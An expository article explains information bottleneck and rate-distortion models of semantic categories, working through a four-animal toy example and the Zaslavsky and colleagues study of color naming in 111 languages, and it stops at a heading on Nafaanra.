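# Information bottleneck and rate-distortion accounts of human semantic categories, and their use in comparing people with AI models

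## How categories can be treated as lossy compression

A semantic category is a set of things that speakers of a language call by one name, such as the colors that English speakers call *blue* or the animals they call *birds*. Information-theoretic accounts treat a whole vocabulary as a form of lossy compression. A JPEG photograph, for example, takes up far less space than the original image because it leaves out detail that viewers will hardly miss. A speaker who says "bird" leaves out the animal's size, plumage and posture, so the listener gets only an approximate idea of it. Researchers ask whether the vocabularies of real languages lose as little meaning as possible for the information they carry. More recently, they have asked the same about artificial agents and language models to compare them with people.

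This work aims to explain why languages differ in their categories and yet resemble one another. English has separate words for *hand* and *arm*, *wood* and *tree*, and *air* and *wind*. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) point out in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* that other languages have a single word for each pair, but that the same or similar meanings also recur in unrelated languages. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) call this constrained variation in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*. Many conceivable meanings seem to have no simple word in any language. According to one well-known proposal, for example, no language has a basic word like *some* or *every* that means "an even number of". A good explanation has to allow for the differences between languages while ruling out most conceivable meanings.

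In *Principles of Categorization* (1978), the psychologist Eleanor Rosch proposed two principles. The first is that categories should provide "maximum information with the least cognitive effort". The second is that people perceive a world in which certain attributes tend to occur together. Wings occur with feathers more often than with fur, so a person who knows that an animal has feathers can predict a good deal else about it. In Rosch's experiments on everyday objects, people asked to list attributes could think of very few that all *furniture* shares, many more that *chairs* share, and hardly any extra ones for *kitchen chairs*. This suggests that calling an object a chair gives much more information than calling it furniture, but calling it a kitchen chair adds little more.

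Rosch said explicitly that these principles concern the categories that a culture has formed and its language encodes, not how children acquire them or adults process them. The same restriction applies to the mathematics below, since a vocabulary can be efficient without any speaker having calculated anything.

Rosch's formulation had no common scale for information and effort. Corter and Gluck (1992) derived a numerical measure of a category's usefulness and related it to information theory. Later accounts measure both information and effort in bits.

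### A speaker, a listener and four animals

Zaslavsky and colleagues start from a simple model of communication about a universe U of things that people may want to talk about. A speaker is often not sure exactly which thing she has seen, so the model treats a meaning as a state of belief, represented by a probability distribution m(u) over the things u in U. A need distribution p(m) records how often each meaning has to be communicated. The speaker chooses a word w with probability q(w|m), and the full set of these probabilities is her naming system, or encoder. The word reaches the listener intact, so all the loss comes from compressing meanings into words.

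A toy case with four animals is small enough to check by hand. The universe consists of a hare, a rabbit, a crow and a raven. Someone who glimpses one of them across a field can tell a mammal from a bird without fail, but is only 80 percent sure which of the two mammals or birds it was. That gives four meanings, all equally frequent, with the probabilities in the order hare, rabbit, crow, raven:

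- probably a hare: (.8, .2, 0, 0)
- probably a rabbit: (.2, .8, 0, 0)
- probably a crow: (0, 0, .8, .2)
- probably a raven: (0, 0, .2, .8)

Here are four ways speakers could name these meanings. They could use one word, *animal*, for all of them. They could use two words that group similar animals, *mammal* and *bird*, or two that group dissimilar ones, with one word for probable hares and probable crows and another for probable rabbits and probable ravens. Or they could use a separate word for each meaning.

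### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

Entropy measures uncertainty. For the meanings it is

H(M) = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m),

where the sum runs over all meanings. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one fair coin toss. Four equally likely meanings have an entropy of 2 bits, which matches the two yes-or-no questions needed to find out which one a speaker has in mind. A speaker's own belief also has an entropy. The distribution (.8, .2, 0, 0) comes to 0.722 bits, the doubt that she has about the animal before she opens her mouth.

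Mutual information is the amount by which one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Between meanings and words it is

I(M;W) = Σ p(m) q(w|m) log₂ [q(w|m) / q(w)],

where q(w) is the overall frequency of the word and the sum runs over all pairs of meaning and word. An equivalent form is H(M) − H(M|W), the uncertainty about the speaker's meaning before the word minus the uncertainty that remains after it. In the information-theoretic account this quantity is the complexity of the naming system. The single word *animal* leaves all 2 bits of uncertainty in place, so its complexity is 0. Hearing *mammal* leaves two equally likely meanings, or 1 bit, so the two-word system has a complexity of 1. Four words leave nothing open and have a complexity of 2.

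The perverse two-word system also has a complexity of 1 bit, because each of its words leaves two equally likely meanings. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik show that when every meaning always gets the same word, this measure depends only on how often speakers use each word, so the shape of the categories has no effect. Adding words does not necessarily raise complexity either. Suppose that speakers have two synonyms for *mammal* and choose between them by tossing a coin. The vocabulary now has three words and their entropy has risen to 1.5 bits, but the complexity is still 1 bit because the coin toss does not depend on the meaning. The measure is therefore limited in that it does not capture the burden of memorizing a vocabulary.

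Accuracy is the mutual information I(W;U) between words and the things meant. Before hearing a word, the listener considers all four animals equally likely, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. *Mammal* leaves only the hare and the rabbit, equally likely, so it supplies 1 bit. The perverse word for probable hares and crows leaves probabilities of (.4, .1, .4, .1), which have an entropy of 1.722 bits, so it supplies only 0.278 bits. The perverse system is as complex as the sensible one but conveys little more than a quarter as much information about the animals. With four words, the listener ends up with the same belief as the speaker, including her 0.722 bits of uncertainty, so accuracy is 1.278 bits. No vocabulary can do better, because the speaker cannot pass on more than she knows. This maximum is I(M;U), the mutual information between meanings and things.

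The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions over the same things:

D[m ‖ m̂] = Σ m(u) log₂ [m(u) / m̂(u)].

Here m is the speaker's belief, m̂ is the listener's reconstruction of it, and the sum runs over the things u. The divergence is zero only when the two are identical. It grows as the listener gives lower probability to things the speaker thinks likely, and it becomes infinite if the listener rules out something the speaker considers possible. Swapping m and m̂ generally changes the value. If the speaker believes (.8, .2, 0, 0) and the listener reconstructs (.5, .5, 0, 0), the divergence is .8 × log₂ 1.6 + .2 × log₂ 0.4, or 0.278 bits.

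### Shannon's rate-distortion problem

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked how far a message can be compressed if the receiver will put up with some error. Shannon (1959), in *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion*, assigned a cost, the distortion, to every pair of an original symbol and the symbol that the receiver gets in its place. He then proved that for each tolerable average distortion there is a definite rate, in bits per symbol, that suffices and cannot be beaten. The modern statement, as in the textbook chapter by Cover and Thomas (1991), *Rate Distortion Theory*, is

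R(D) = the minimum of I(X;X̂) over all encoders whose expected distortion is at most D,

where X is the original and X̂ the reproduction. The function never rises as D grows, and it is convex, so each further reduction in distortion costs at least as many bits as the one before. For a bell-shaped (Gaussian) source and squared error, every additional bit cuts the smallest possible distortion to a quarter.

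Shannon's limit holds for encoders that collect a long run of symbols and compress them together. For Gaussian data at one bit per number, Cover and Thomas show that coding the numbers one at a time leaves an error of 0.363 times the variance, while coding them in long blocks can reduce it to 0.25 times the variance. A speaker who names one animal at a time can't compress in blocks. The complexity of a naming system is therefore best understood as the strength of the statistical relationship between meanings and words, which need not equal the number of binary signals needed to transmit each word.

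Researchers also have to choose how to measure distortion. Squared error is the usual choice for continuous quantities, and some studies of language models score categories by squared distance between embeddings, the vectors a model uses to represent words. But squared error can be a poor measure of the differences people perceive. In an example from Cover and Thomas, shifting a speech recording very slightly in time produces a large squared error, though a human listener hears the same thing.

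### The information bottleneck

In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) started from the problem that the choice of distortion measure is arbitrary. They argued that choosing one means choosing which features of a signal matter, and that usually nobody knows these in advance. But researchers often have a second variable that determines what is relevant, such as the transcript of a speech recording. Tishby and colleagues therefore proposed compressing the signal while keeping as much information as possible about the second variable. The "bottleneck" is the limited set of code words through which all of this information must pass.

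For vocabularies the signal is the speaker's meaning M, the code word is the word W, and the relevant variable is the thing U. Zaslavsky and colleagues write the objective as

F = I(M;W) − beta × I(W;U),

to be made as small as possible. The first term is complexity and the second is accuracy, and beta sets how many bits of complexity one bit of accuracy is worth.

The distortion has not vanished from the problem. It returns by way of the listener. Given the speaker's naming system and the need distribution, Bayes' rule yields q(m|w), the probability of each meaning once the word is known. The Bayesian listener averages the possible meanings with these weights:

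m̂(u|w) = Σ q(m|w) m(u).

She therefore interprets *mammal* as (.5, .5, 0, 0), halfway between the two mammal meanings. Zaslavsky and colleagues prove that no listener can do better with a given speaker. The listener's choice doesn't affect complexity, so she can help only by reducing the expected divergence, which is smallest when she interprets each word as the average of its possible meanings. A listener who took *mammal* to mean "probably a hare" would be exactly right half the time and have a divergence of 1.2 bits the other half, for an average of 0.6 bits, compared with 0.278 for the Bayesian listener.

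With this listener in place, distortion and accuracy add up to a constant. Write m₀(u) for the listener's belief before any word. The logarithm in the divergence then splits in two:

log [m(u) / m̂(u|w)] = log [m(u) / m₀(u)] − log [m̂(u|w) / m₀(u)].

Averaged over meanings and things, the first part gives I(M;U), everything the speaker knows about the thing. In the second part, averaging over the meanings behind a word turns m(u) into m̂(u|w), and the result is I(W;U). Hence

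expected distortion = I(M;U) − I(W;U).

No naming system can change I(M;U), so minimizing distortion is the same as maximizing accuracy. In the example, accuracy and distortion add up to 1.278 in every row below, apart from rounding.

| Naming system | Complexity | Accuracy | Expected distortion | F at beta = 2 | F at beta = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 0 | 0 | 1.278 | 0 | 0 |
| Two sensible words | 1 | 1 | 0.278 | −1 | −3 |
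| Two perverse words | 1 | 0.278 | 1 | 0.444 | −0.112 |
| Four words | 2 | 1.278 | 0 | −0.556 | −3.112 |

The identity also shows how the information bottleneck is a rate-distortion problem. Minimizing F is the same as minimizing complexity plus beta times expected divergence, which is Shannon's trade-off with the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the distortion. In the usual version, the distortion between each symbol and each code word is fixed from the start, but here it depends on how the listener interprets the word, which changes whenever the speaker's use of words changes. Zaslavsky and colleagues note that letting the listener's reconstruction range over all possible probability distributions restores the standard form. The divergence between any two distributions is fixed, and the word is then only a label for the distribution the listener reconstructs.

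*On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020), a review of the method, describes the original choice of mutual information for both terms as apparently based on an intuition about relevance, not derived from a well-posed coding problem. Later work supplied such a problem, source coding under logarithmic loss, in which the receiver replies with a probability distribution and is penalized more the less probability it gave to the truth. The listener in the naming model does something close to this, which makes the accuracy term easier to defend than the complexity term, which still has the oddity about synonyms.

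### Beta and the limit of efficiency

Every naming system can be plotted by its complexity and accuracy. The highest accuracy attainable at each level of complexity forms the IB curve, so no system can lie above it, and efficient systems lie on it or just below. Zaslavsky and colleagues found that the color vocabularies of 111 languages lie close to the curve. The curve contains many equally legitimate solutions, which partly answers the opening question. Two languages may differ greatly because they sit at different points along it, and still share whatever the efficient solutions have in common.

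Beta determines which point on the curve is optimal. The slope at that point is 1/beta, so a higher beta moves the optimum to the right, where the same gain in accuracy requires a larger increase in complexity.

In *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (2018), a shorter paper on the color model, Zaslavsky and colleagues note that a single word is optimal for any beta from 0 to 1. Words depend on things only through the speaker's meaning, so they cannot carry more information about the things than about the meaning. Accuracy therefore cannot exceed complexity. When accuracy is given less weight than complexity, the accuracy gained by using more than one word cannot outweigh the added complexity.

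In the animal example, one word scores 0 and two sensible words score 1 − beta, so two words have the better (lower) score once beta exceeds 1. This first split is sudden and complete because speakers are never in doubt between a mammal and a bird, which means every bit a word carries about that part of the meaning is also a bit about the animal. When beta is exactly 1, every degree of separation between *mammal* and *bird*, from none to full, scores 0, but when beta is even slightly higher, full separation is best.

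Distinguishing hare from rabbit adds less accuracy per bit of complexity. Going from two words to four adds 1 bit of complexity but only 0.278 bits of accuracy, so four strictly separate words beat two only when beta exceeds 1/0.278, or 3.60. However, the two-word system stops being optimal at a much lower beta.

### The three equations and soft categories

Tishby and colleagues derived the form that any optimal encoder must have. In the notation of naming, with D(m,w) for the divergence between a meaning m and the listener's reading of the word w, three equations have to hold at the same time:

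q(w|m) = q(w) × 2^(−beta × D(m,w)) / Z(m)

q(w) = Σ p(m) q(w|m)

m̂(u|w) = Σ q(m|w) m(u)

Z(m) is the number that makes the probabilities for each meaning add up to 1. The original papers use natural logarithms and powers of e, which is equivalent. In the first equation, the speaker favors words that are common and that the listener will interpret in a way close to what she means. Beta sets how strictly she does so. The second equation gives the word frequencies that follow from her choices, and the third is the Bayesian listener again.

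The naming system, the word frequencies and the listener's readings each depend on the other two, so the algorithm finds them by iteration. It starts from a guess at the naming system, works out the word frequencies and the listener's readings, uses them to compute a new naming system, and repeats until nothing changes. Tishby and colleagues proved that this process converges. It extends the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, the standard method for computing R(D), by adding a step that updates the listener's readings. Because of this step, the algorithm may settle on a solution that is only better than its neighbors, whereas Blahut–Arimoto always reaches the best solution for its fixed set of reproductions.

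Suppose that speakers start by calling a probable hare *hare* 60 percent of the time and *rabbit* 40 percent, with the reverse for a probable rabbit and the same pattern for the two birds. At a beta of 2, one round of the algorithm lowers the preference to 57 percent and the next to 55, and it keeps falling until speakers use the two words interchangeably. At a beta of 3, the preference rises to 60.7 percent, then 61.4, and keeps growing until it settles at 77 percent.

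The 77 percent figure is consistent with the first equation. The listener now reads *hare* as roughly (.66, .34, 0, 0). For a speaker who means "probably a hare", the divergence is 0.066 bits to *hare* and 0.653 bits to *rabbit*, a difference of 0.587. Two to the power of 3 × 0.587 is about 3.4, and odds of 3.4 to 1 are 77 percent. The bird words have zero probability because a listener who hears a word like *crow* rules out hares, which makes the divergence infinite.

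These are soft categories. No sharp line separates what speakers call *hare* from what they call *rabbit*, and the same speaker in the same situation will sometimes use one and sometimes the other. This inconsistency is the best solution available here, though it can look like sloppiness. At a beta of 3, the soft system has a complexity of 1.23 bits and an accuracy of 1.08, for an F of −2.01, where lower is better. That is only slightly better than the −2 for two sensible words, while four strict words have an F of −1.83.

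The result depends on how one measures complexity. If a researcher instead fixes the number of words and minimizes only distortion, the best speaker always uses the word with the smallest divergence, and the categories have hard edges. In the information bottleneck, soft categories reduce complexity because a speaker who wavers between two words conveys less about her meaning. The soft system at a beta of 3 still has four equally frequent words, so a plain binary code would need 2 bits to send each of them.

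### Phase transitions

The hare and rabbit words begin to separate at a beta of about 2.78. Suppose speakers use the matching word with probability 1/2 + e, where e is tiny. A listener who hears *hare* then gives the hare a probability of 1/2 + 0.6e, where 0.6 is the difference between .8 and .2. The listener's belief shifts by less than e because the speaker herself is unsure. For such small departures from even odds, information grows with the square of the departure, so the extra accuracy is 0.6 squared, or 0.36, times the extra complexity. The extra accuracy, weighted by beta, outweighs the extra complexity only if beta × 0.36 is greater than 1, which means a beta above 1/0.36, or about 2.78.

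Below that value the words *hare* and *rabbit* may both exist, but speakers use them as synonyms and the system behaves as if it had two words. Above it the preference for the matching word grows quickly:

| Beta | Probability of the matching word | Complexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2.78 | 50% (synonyms) | 1 | 1 |
| 2.8 | 60% | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 77% | 1.23 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 95% | 1.70 | 1.22 |
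| 5 | 98% | 1.86 | 1.26 |
| without limit | 100% | 2 | 1.278 |

Physicists use the term phase transition for this type of change, in which a smooth increase in one parameter produces a new structure at a critical value. The comparison has a mathematical basis, since beta plays the same role in these equations as inverse temperature does in statistical physics. Tishby and colleagues describe the splits as second-order transitions, meaning that the new structure grows from nothing instead of appearing at full strength. The hare and rabbit words fit that description, but the split between mammals and birds does not, because the toy example keeps those two groups completely separate.

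The example's IB curve rises in a straight line of slope 1 from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where it has a corner. It then follows an arc that starts with a slope of 0.36 and flattens towards (2, 1.278). The best system is at the corner for every beta from 1 to 2.78.

The transitions make the curve harder to compute. If the two words start out as exact synonyms, the algorithm keeps them identical at any beta, because nothing favors one over the other. Researchers therefore use deterministic annealing, in which they move along the curve in small steps and start each computation from the previous solution. Zaslavsky and colleagues ran this procedure in reverse for the color model, starting with a separate word for every meaning and letting the words merge as they lowered beta through 1,500 values.

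The critical values also depend on m(u), which the researcher has to supply. If the observers were 95 percent sure instead of 80, hares and rabbits would split into separate categories at a beta of 1.23 instead of 2.78. If the observers were never in doubt, each meaning would pick out exactly one animal, and accuracy would equal complexity for every vocabulary. The perverse two-word system would then be as efficient as the sensible one. The reasons for grouping hares with rabbits enter the calculation only through the overlap between the meanings, so Tishby and colleagues' method replaces the choice of a distortion measure with a choice of m(u).

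## Color naming in 111 languages

For colors, researchers can base m(u) on vision science measurements of how similar colors look to people. They also have the names that speakers of many languages gave to the same set of colors. Zaslavsky and colleagues combined the two to test whether real color vocabularies are efficient. Their calculation also bears on an older dispute about how languages acquire color words.

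### Two views of how color words arise

In *Basic Color Terms* (1969), Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed that languages add color words in a largely fixed order. They counted only basic terms, excluding expressions such as *light blue*, *carrot-colored* and *taupe*. In their account, every language has a word for dark colors and a word for light ones. The third word is for red, the next two are for green and yellow in either order, and the sixth is for blue, followed by brown and the rest. Each new word divides the existing categories more finely, so a language moves through distinct stages.

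The early words cover much more than their English translations suggest. In a language with two major color words, one typically covers white, red and yellow, and the other covers black, green and blue. In a language with three, one typically covers white, another covers red and yellow, and the third covers black, green and blue.

Hannah Haynie's 2016 paper on the evolution of color terms found broad support for Berlin and Kay's theory. It also found extensive evidence that languages lose color words as well as gain them, which would not be expected if color terms developed in a one-way sequence.

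The rival view is that a language need not divide up all of color space at every stage of its development. In *Yeli Dnye and the Theory of Basic Color Terms* (2000), Levinson used a case study of Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea, to dispute the claim that all languages treat color as a single domain and name all of it. Levinson and the anthropologist Robert MacLaury suggested that a new category may emerge gradually, in a region of color space that speakers previously named inconsistently. Such inconsistent naming seems inefficient, because a listener learns little from a word that speakers apply haphazardly. It was therefore unclear whether a theory of efficient vocabularies could account for Levinson's evidence.

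The data are also disputed. *Communication efficiency of color naming across languages provides a new framework* (2020) points out that the support for Berlin and Kay comes from the World Color Survey (WCS), in which speakers picked the best example of each color term. The paper argues that complex instructions and chips that confounded hue with saturation probably influenced those choices. Zaslavsky and colleagues avoid part of this problem by analyzing the names that speakers gave to all the chips instead of the best examples they picked, but they use the same chips.

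### An earlier model that counts words

Terry Regier, Charles Kemp and Paul Kay had already explained color categories by efficiency in 2015. In their model, the speaker has one exact color in mind, and the listener infers a probability distribution over colors from the speaker's word. Information loss is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the speaker's distribution, which is concentrated on that one color, and the listener's. Complexity is the number of major color terms, meaning terms that are the most common name for at least 10 of the 330 chips in the WCS. For a given number of terms, the most efficient system is the one with the least information loss.

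These theoretically efficient systems broadly match the main patterns in the world's languages and correspond roughly to the early stages of Berlin and Kay's sequence. But the model gives one best map for four terms and another for five, with none for a language changing from four to five. It also assumes that each color has exactly one name. Zaslavsky and colleagues say this is false and describe color categories as a standard example of soft categories, to which colors belong in varying degrees.

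To compare the two ideas of efficiency fairly, they built an adjusted version of the older model, called RKK+. It has the same probabilistic meanings, need distribution and Bayesian listener as their own information bottleneck model, and it allows speakers to vary their words. The main remaining difference is that complexity in RKK+ is the logarithm of the number of major terms, while in the information bottleneck it is the amount of information that words carry about meanings. Both are measured in bits.

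That difference brings back the hard boundaries, because varying the word used for a chip doesn't reduce complexity when complexity is just the number of words. Zaslavsky and colleagues found the best RKK+ systems by assigning each chip to the word with the smallest divergence, recomputing how the listener interprets each word, and repeating until nothing changed. They ran this procedure from 300 random starting points for every vocabulary size from 2 to 11 and kept the best result. Mathematically, RKK+ is the information bottleneck with a limited vocabulary as beta goes to infinity, so that only accuracy counts.

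Another drawback of counting words is that the measure may not apply outside color. Regier, Kemp and Kay chose their measure of complexity separately for each domain. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication* (2023) lists evidence for a trade-off between simplicity and informativeness in domains including kinship terms, container names, season names and numerals. It credits the 2018 color study with giving this idea "a firm theoretical foundation", since the information bottleneck was not designed for vocabularies.

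### From chips to naming systems

The WCS palette has 320 chromatic chips and 10 neutral ones ranging from white to black. The chromatic chips form a grid of 40 equally spaced hues and 8 levels of lightness, and each is as saturated as possible for its hue and lightness. Native speakers of 110 languages of nonindustrialized societies named these chips. Zaslavsky and colleagues added English, using data that Delwin Lindsey and Angela Brown collected with the same chips.

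For each language, they calculated the proportion of speakers who used each word for each chip. If 15 out of 25 speakers call a chip by a certain word, that word has a probability of 0.6 for that chip. These probabilities make up the language's naming system, q(w|m), which describes an imaginary representative speaker.

Because the naming probabilities are pooled across speakers, a chip can have two names with a probability of one half each either because every speaker is undecided or because half of them firmly use one word and half the other. A good fit to the pooled probabilities is therefore evidence about the community's shared system, but it doesn't show whether individual speakers have soft categories.

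Zaslavsky and colleagues left fifteen of the WCS languages out of the main scores because, after minor terms were removed, some chips in those languages had fewer than five responses. That left 96 languages for the quantitative comparison, though they also plotted the results for all 111.

### What a speaker means by a color

The model places the chips in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which the distance between two nearby colors roughly matches how different they look. A speaker who sees chip c has a belief about the color that spreads out around c in all directions:

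m(u) ∝ exp(−‖u − c‖² / 2σ²).

Here ‖u − c‖ is the distance from c to another color u, and σ² is the variance, which Zaslavsky and colleagues set to 64. So σ is 8 CIELAB units, a distance at which people can comfortably tell two colors apart. A chip 8 units from c gets 61 percent as much probability as c itself, a chip 16 units away gets 14 percent, and a chip 24 units away gets 1 percent. The speaker is therefore unsure only among similar colors and would not confuse a red with a green.

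With meanings of this shape, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the meanings of two chips grows roughly with the square of the distance between the chips. If the chips filled the space evenly, the divergence would be 0.72 bits for chips 8 units apart and 2.9 bits for chips 16 units apart. A word therefore loses little accuracy if it covers a compact group of similar colors, but a lot if it joins distant ones.

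The model also requires an estimate of how often speakers communicate each color. No survey recorded this for the 111 languages, so Zaslavsky and colleagues inferred it from the naming data. For each language, they found the distribution over chips that would make a word as informative as possible about the chip. Suppose speakers always call one chip *green*, always call another *blue*, and use each word half of the time for a third. Words are most informative if the first two chips each come up half of the time and the third never does. The method therefore gives more weight to colors that speakers name consistently. Zaslavsky and colleagues call the result a least informative distribution, because it adds as few assumptions as possible to the naming data.

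They then used the average of these distributions as the need distribution for every language. Its entropy is 7.41 bits, equivalent to about 170 equally likely chips, compared with 8.36 bits if all 330 were equally likely. A language with a separate word for every chip would therefore have a complexity of 7.41 bits. Eleven equally frequent words with sharp boundaries would have a complexity of 3.46 bits.

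To limit the risk of inferring need from the same names that the model has to explain, Zaslavsky and colleagues used fivefold cross-validation. They divided the languages into five groups, estimated the need distribution from four of them, scored the languages in the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been left out once. So no language contributed to the need distribution used to score it. The method also does not favor low complexity, because scoring a language with the distribution inferred from its own names would make its complexity as high as possible.

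### Fitting beta and scoring the fit

The need distribution and the perceptual model are the same for all languages. Only beta varies. For each language Zaslavsky and colleagues searched for the beta at which the language's score F comes closest to the best possible score, and then divided the remaining gap by beta to get the efficiency loss. In full, the loss is

(complexity of the language − complexity of the optimum) / beta − (accuracy of the language − accuracy of the optimum).

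When the language and the optimal system have the same complexity, the first part is zero, and the loss is the optimal system's accuracy minus the language's, in bits.

A low efficiency loss alone doesn't show that the model explains color naming. A language with one word for all colors would have a loss of 0, since a single word is optimal when beta is 1. Zaslavsky and colleagues therefore also compared each language's categories with those of the optimal system at the fitted beta. For this they devised gNID, a generalization of a standard measure called normalized information distance (NID).

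The idea is to have two people name the same color without hearing each other. One uses the naming system of the language and the other uses the optimal system. If the two systems divide colors in the same way, the first person's word reveals a lot about the second person's. The measure is

gNID = 1 − I(W₁;W₂) / max{I(W₁;W₁′), I(W₂;W₂′)}.

W₁ and W₂ are the words from the two systems, and W₁′ and W₂′ are the words of a second, independent speaker of each system. The denominator is the information shared by two speakers of the same system, using whichever system has the larger value. Two copies of one system score 0, and two systems whose words are unrelated score 1. The score does not depend on what the words sound like. gNID is not a true distance because it can be negative, but Zaslavsky and colleagues found no negative values when they compared languages with optimal systems.

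The toy example of hares and rabbits shows what the generalization adds. At a beta of 3, speakers used the matching word 77 percent of the time. A map showing only the most common word for each meaning would be the same for these speakers as for speakers who always use the matching word, so the NID between the two maps is 0. But the gNID between the two groups' full naming systems is about 0.39, because the first group's words are a much less reliable guide to what anyone else would say.

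### The results

The scores below are averages over the left-out languages, with standard deviations in brackets. Lower is better in every row except the last.

| Measure | Information bottleneck | RKK+ |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency loss | 0.18 (0.07) | 0.70 (0.23) |
| gNID, full naming probabilities | 0.18 (0.10) | 0.47 (0.10) |
| NID, most common name per chip | 0.31 (0.07) | 0.32 (0.10) |
| Fitted beta | 1.03 (0.01) | none |

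Compared with RKK+, the information bottleneck model reduces efficiency loss by 74 percent and gNID by 61 percent. The two models perform almost equally well on maps with one name per chip, and RKK+ did slightly better on these maps when Zaslavsky and colleagues treated all chips as equally likely. The information bottleneck model is therefore little better for locating the main categories, but it can predict how consistently people use the words. RKK+ cannot, because its optimal speakers are always consistent.

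The two efficiency losses should be compared with care, because each is the distance to a different optimum. In RKK+ the optimum is the best hard-edged system with the same number of major terms, and soft boundaries count only as lost accuracy. The soft four-word system for animals conveys 0.2 bits less than four strict words, so RKK+ would give it a loss of 0.2. In the information bottleneck the same softness lowers complexity by 0.77 bits, and the loss at a beta of 3 is 0. The gap between 0.70 and 0.18 shows that languages look much more efficient when soft boundaries are credited with lowering complexity. It is not evidence of any further inefficiency.

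Two technical differences could have biased the comparison with RKK+, but neither accounts for the main model's advantage. RKK+ considers only major terms, and it compares each language with an optimum of the same complexity, whereas the main model's fitted beta may give an optimum somewhat more or less complex than the language. When Zaslavsky and colleagues forced the two complexities to match, the efficiency loss was still 0.18 and the gNID was 0.21. When they restricted the main model to major terms, the efficiency loss was 0.14 and the gNID was 0.20.

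For 93 percent of the languages, the actual naming system also had a lower efficiency loss than every version in which the same categories were shifted around the hue circle. Another group, Gyevnar, Dagan and colleagues (2022), has since replicated the model in *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning*, as part of a study of how learners acquire color names.

### What a beta just above 1 means

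At a beta of 1.03, one bit of accuracy counts as much as 1.03 bits of complexity. The slope of the IB curve is 1/1.03, so a small increase in complexity adds about 97 percent as much accuracy. The slope never exceeds 1, so languages are on the steepest part of the curve, before the gains in accuracy from extra complexity begin to shrink. Zaslavsky and colleagues conclude that languages favor accuracy only slightly over simplicity.

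Such a slight preference for accuracy over complexity can support a vocabulary like that of English because the speaker in the model is unsure only among similar colors, while a category such as green covers a wide range of them. When she distinguishes green from red, almost all the information in her word is about the color itself, so the distinction is worth making as soon as accuracy counts a little more than complexity. Likewise, in the animal example, the surer the observers are of what they saw, the lower the beta at which hares and rabbits get separate words.

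For color, the thresholds for the main categories therefore lie close together just above 1, and tiny differences in beta correspond to very different vocabularies. English has a fitted beta of 1.085 in the main analysis. When Zaslavsky and colleagues repeated the analysis in another perceptual space, CIELUV, they found values of 1.012 for Culina, 1.017 for Agarabi, 1.019 for Dyimini and 1.046 for English, listed in order of increasing complexity. The languages fall in the same order as in the main analysis, but the value for English is lower. A beta of 1.03 thus depends on both the languages and the assumed perceptual model, and it would be a mistake to compare it with a beta from another domain as if it measured how much speakers care about accuracy.

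The model nevertheless needs only one number per language once the perceptual model and the need distribution are set. From that number, it predicts how many color words the language has, where their centers lie and how sharp their boundaries are. It allows up to 330 words.

### Categories that appear gradually

The equations of the information bottleneck predict how soft the boundaries between categories are. For two equally common words, the odds that a speaker chooses the one that fits the color better are 2^(beta × d), where d is the difference in divergence in bits. At a beta of 1.03, the better word has a probability of 67 percent if its advantage is 1 bit, 89 percent if it is 3 bits, and 97 percent if it is 5 bits. The model therefore predicts that people will agree on the name near the middle of a category and disagree over a wide area between categories. In RKK+, the better word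 has a probability of 100 percent in all three cases.

As beta rises from 1, the optimal system starts with a single category and gains new ones at critical values. These phase transitions correspond to the distinct stages in Berlin and Kay's theory. But a new category starts with very little probability, in a region where other words still dominate. Until it becomes the most common name for some chip, it is visible only in the full naming probabilities, not on a map of the most common names. Zaslavsky and colleagues argue that this reconciles the two views, because the number of categories changes in steps, as Berlin and Kay held, while each category establishes itself gradually in a poorly named region, as Levinson and MacLaury held.

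Culina, a language of Brazil and Peru, illustrates the earliest phase. Its fitted beta lies just past the point where a green category emerges. Green has no area on the map of its most common color names or on the corresponding map for the optimal system, but in both the data and the optimal system, a green word has a small probability across part of the hue range. The model predicts that some languages should have a word like this, which researchers could easily dismiss as noise in the survey.

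Agarabi, a language of Papua New Guinea, and Dyimini, a language of Côte d'Ivoire, each have six major color categories. A model that counts words gives them the same complexity. The information bottleneck model places them at two nearby points just past the transition where a blue category emerges, and gives Dyimini the higher complexity. The blue category is well established in Dyimini, but Agarabi speakers agree much less about it. The information bottleneck model predicts poor agreement about blue in languages with a beta between about 1.026 and 1.033. Aguacatec and Berik, two other languages in the WCS, also fit this pattern.

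English lies much farther along the curve. The model fits it fairly well, even though the need distribution comes almost entirely from WCS languages, which have fewer categories. However, English has a category for pink, which appears in the optimal systems only at a higher beta than the one fitted to English. Zaslavsky and colleagues suggest that the need distribution, the perceptual model or the estimate of beta may be inaccurate, but their results do not show which.

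### Yellow comes too early

The model's most serious failure is at the simple end of the curve. Yellow emerges first, followed by black, white and red. The simplest vocabularies in the WCS have categories for black, white and red, but none has the dominant yellow category that the model predicts. In Berlin and Kay's sequence, yellow comes only after red.

The error probably comes from the shape of the color space. The chips lie unevenly in CIELAB, and the yellow ones stand out from the rest. A group of colors that overlaps little with all the others takes the least information to distinguish, so it splits off first. Yellow still comes first when all chips are equally likely, so the need distribution can't be the main cause. When Zaslavsky and colleagues switched from CIELAB to CIELUV, a red category appeared much earlier in the sequence, so the order depends at least partly on the coordinates.

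The criticism that the WCS chips confound hue with saturation is also relevant here. The survey used the most saturated chip available at each point of the grid, and the maximum saturation varies by hue. Yellow's prominence may therefore partly reflect the chips rather than the colors people see in daily life. If so, chips that better represented everyday colors might remove some of the discrepancy, but these data are not enough to test this.

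Zaslavsky and colleagues offer another explanation, that the simplest vocabularies are reasonably efficient without being optimal. These vocabularies do all lie close to the curve, but the explanation implies that a language can be close to the limit of efficiency and still have different categories from the optimal system. For languages with few color words, efficiency therefore narrows down the possible vocabularies but does not explain why speakers have a category for red and not for yellow. The model explains the order of color terms much better for the later categories, such as green and blue, than for the first ones.

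### Nafaanra over four decades

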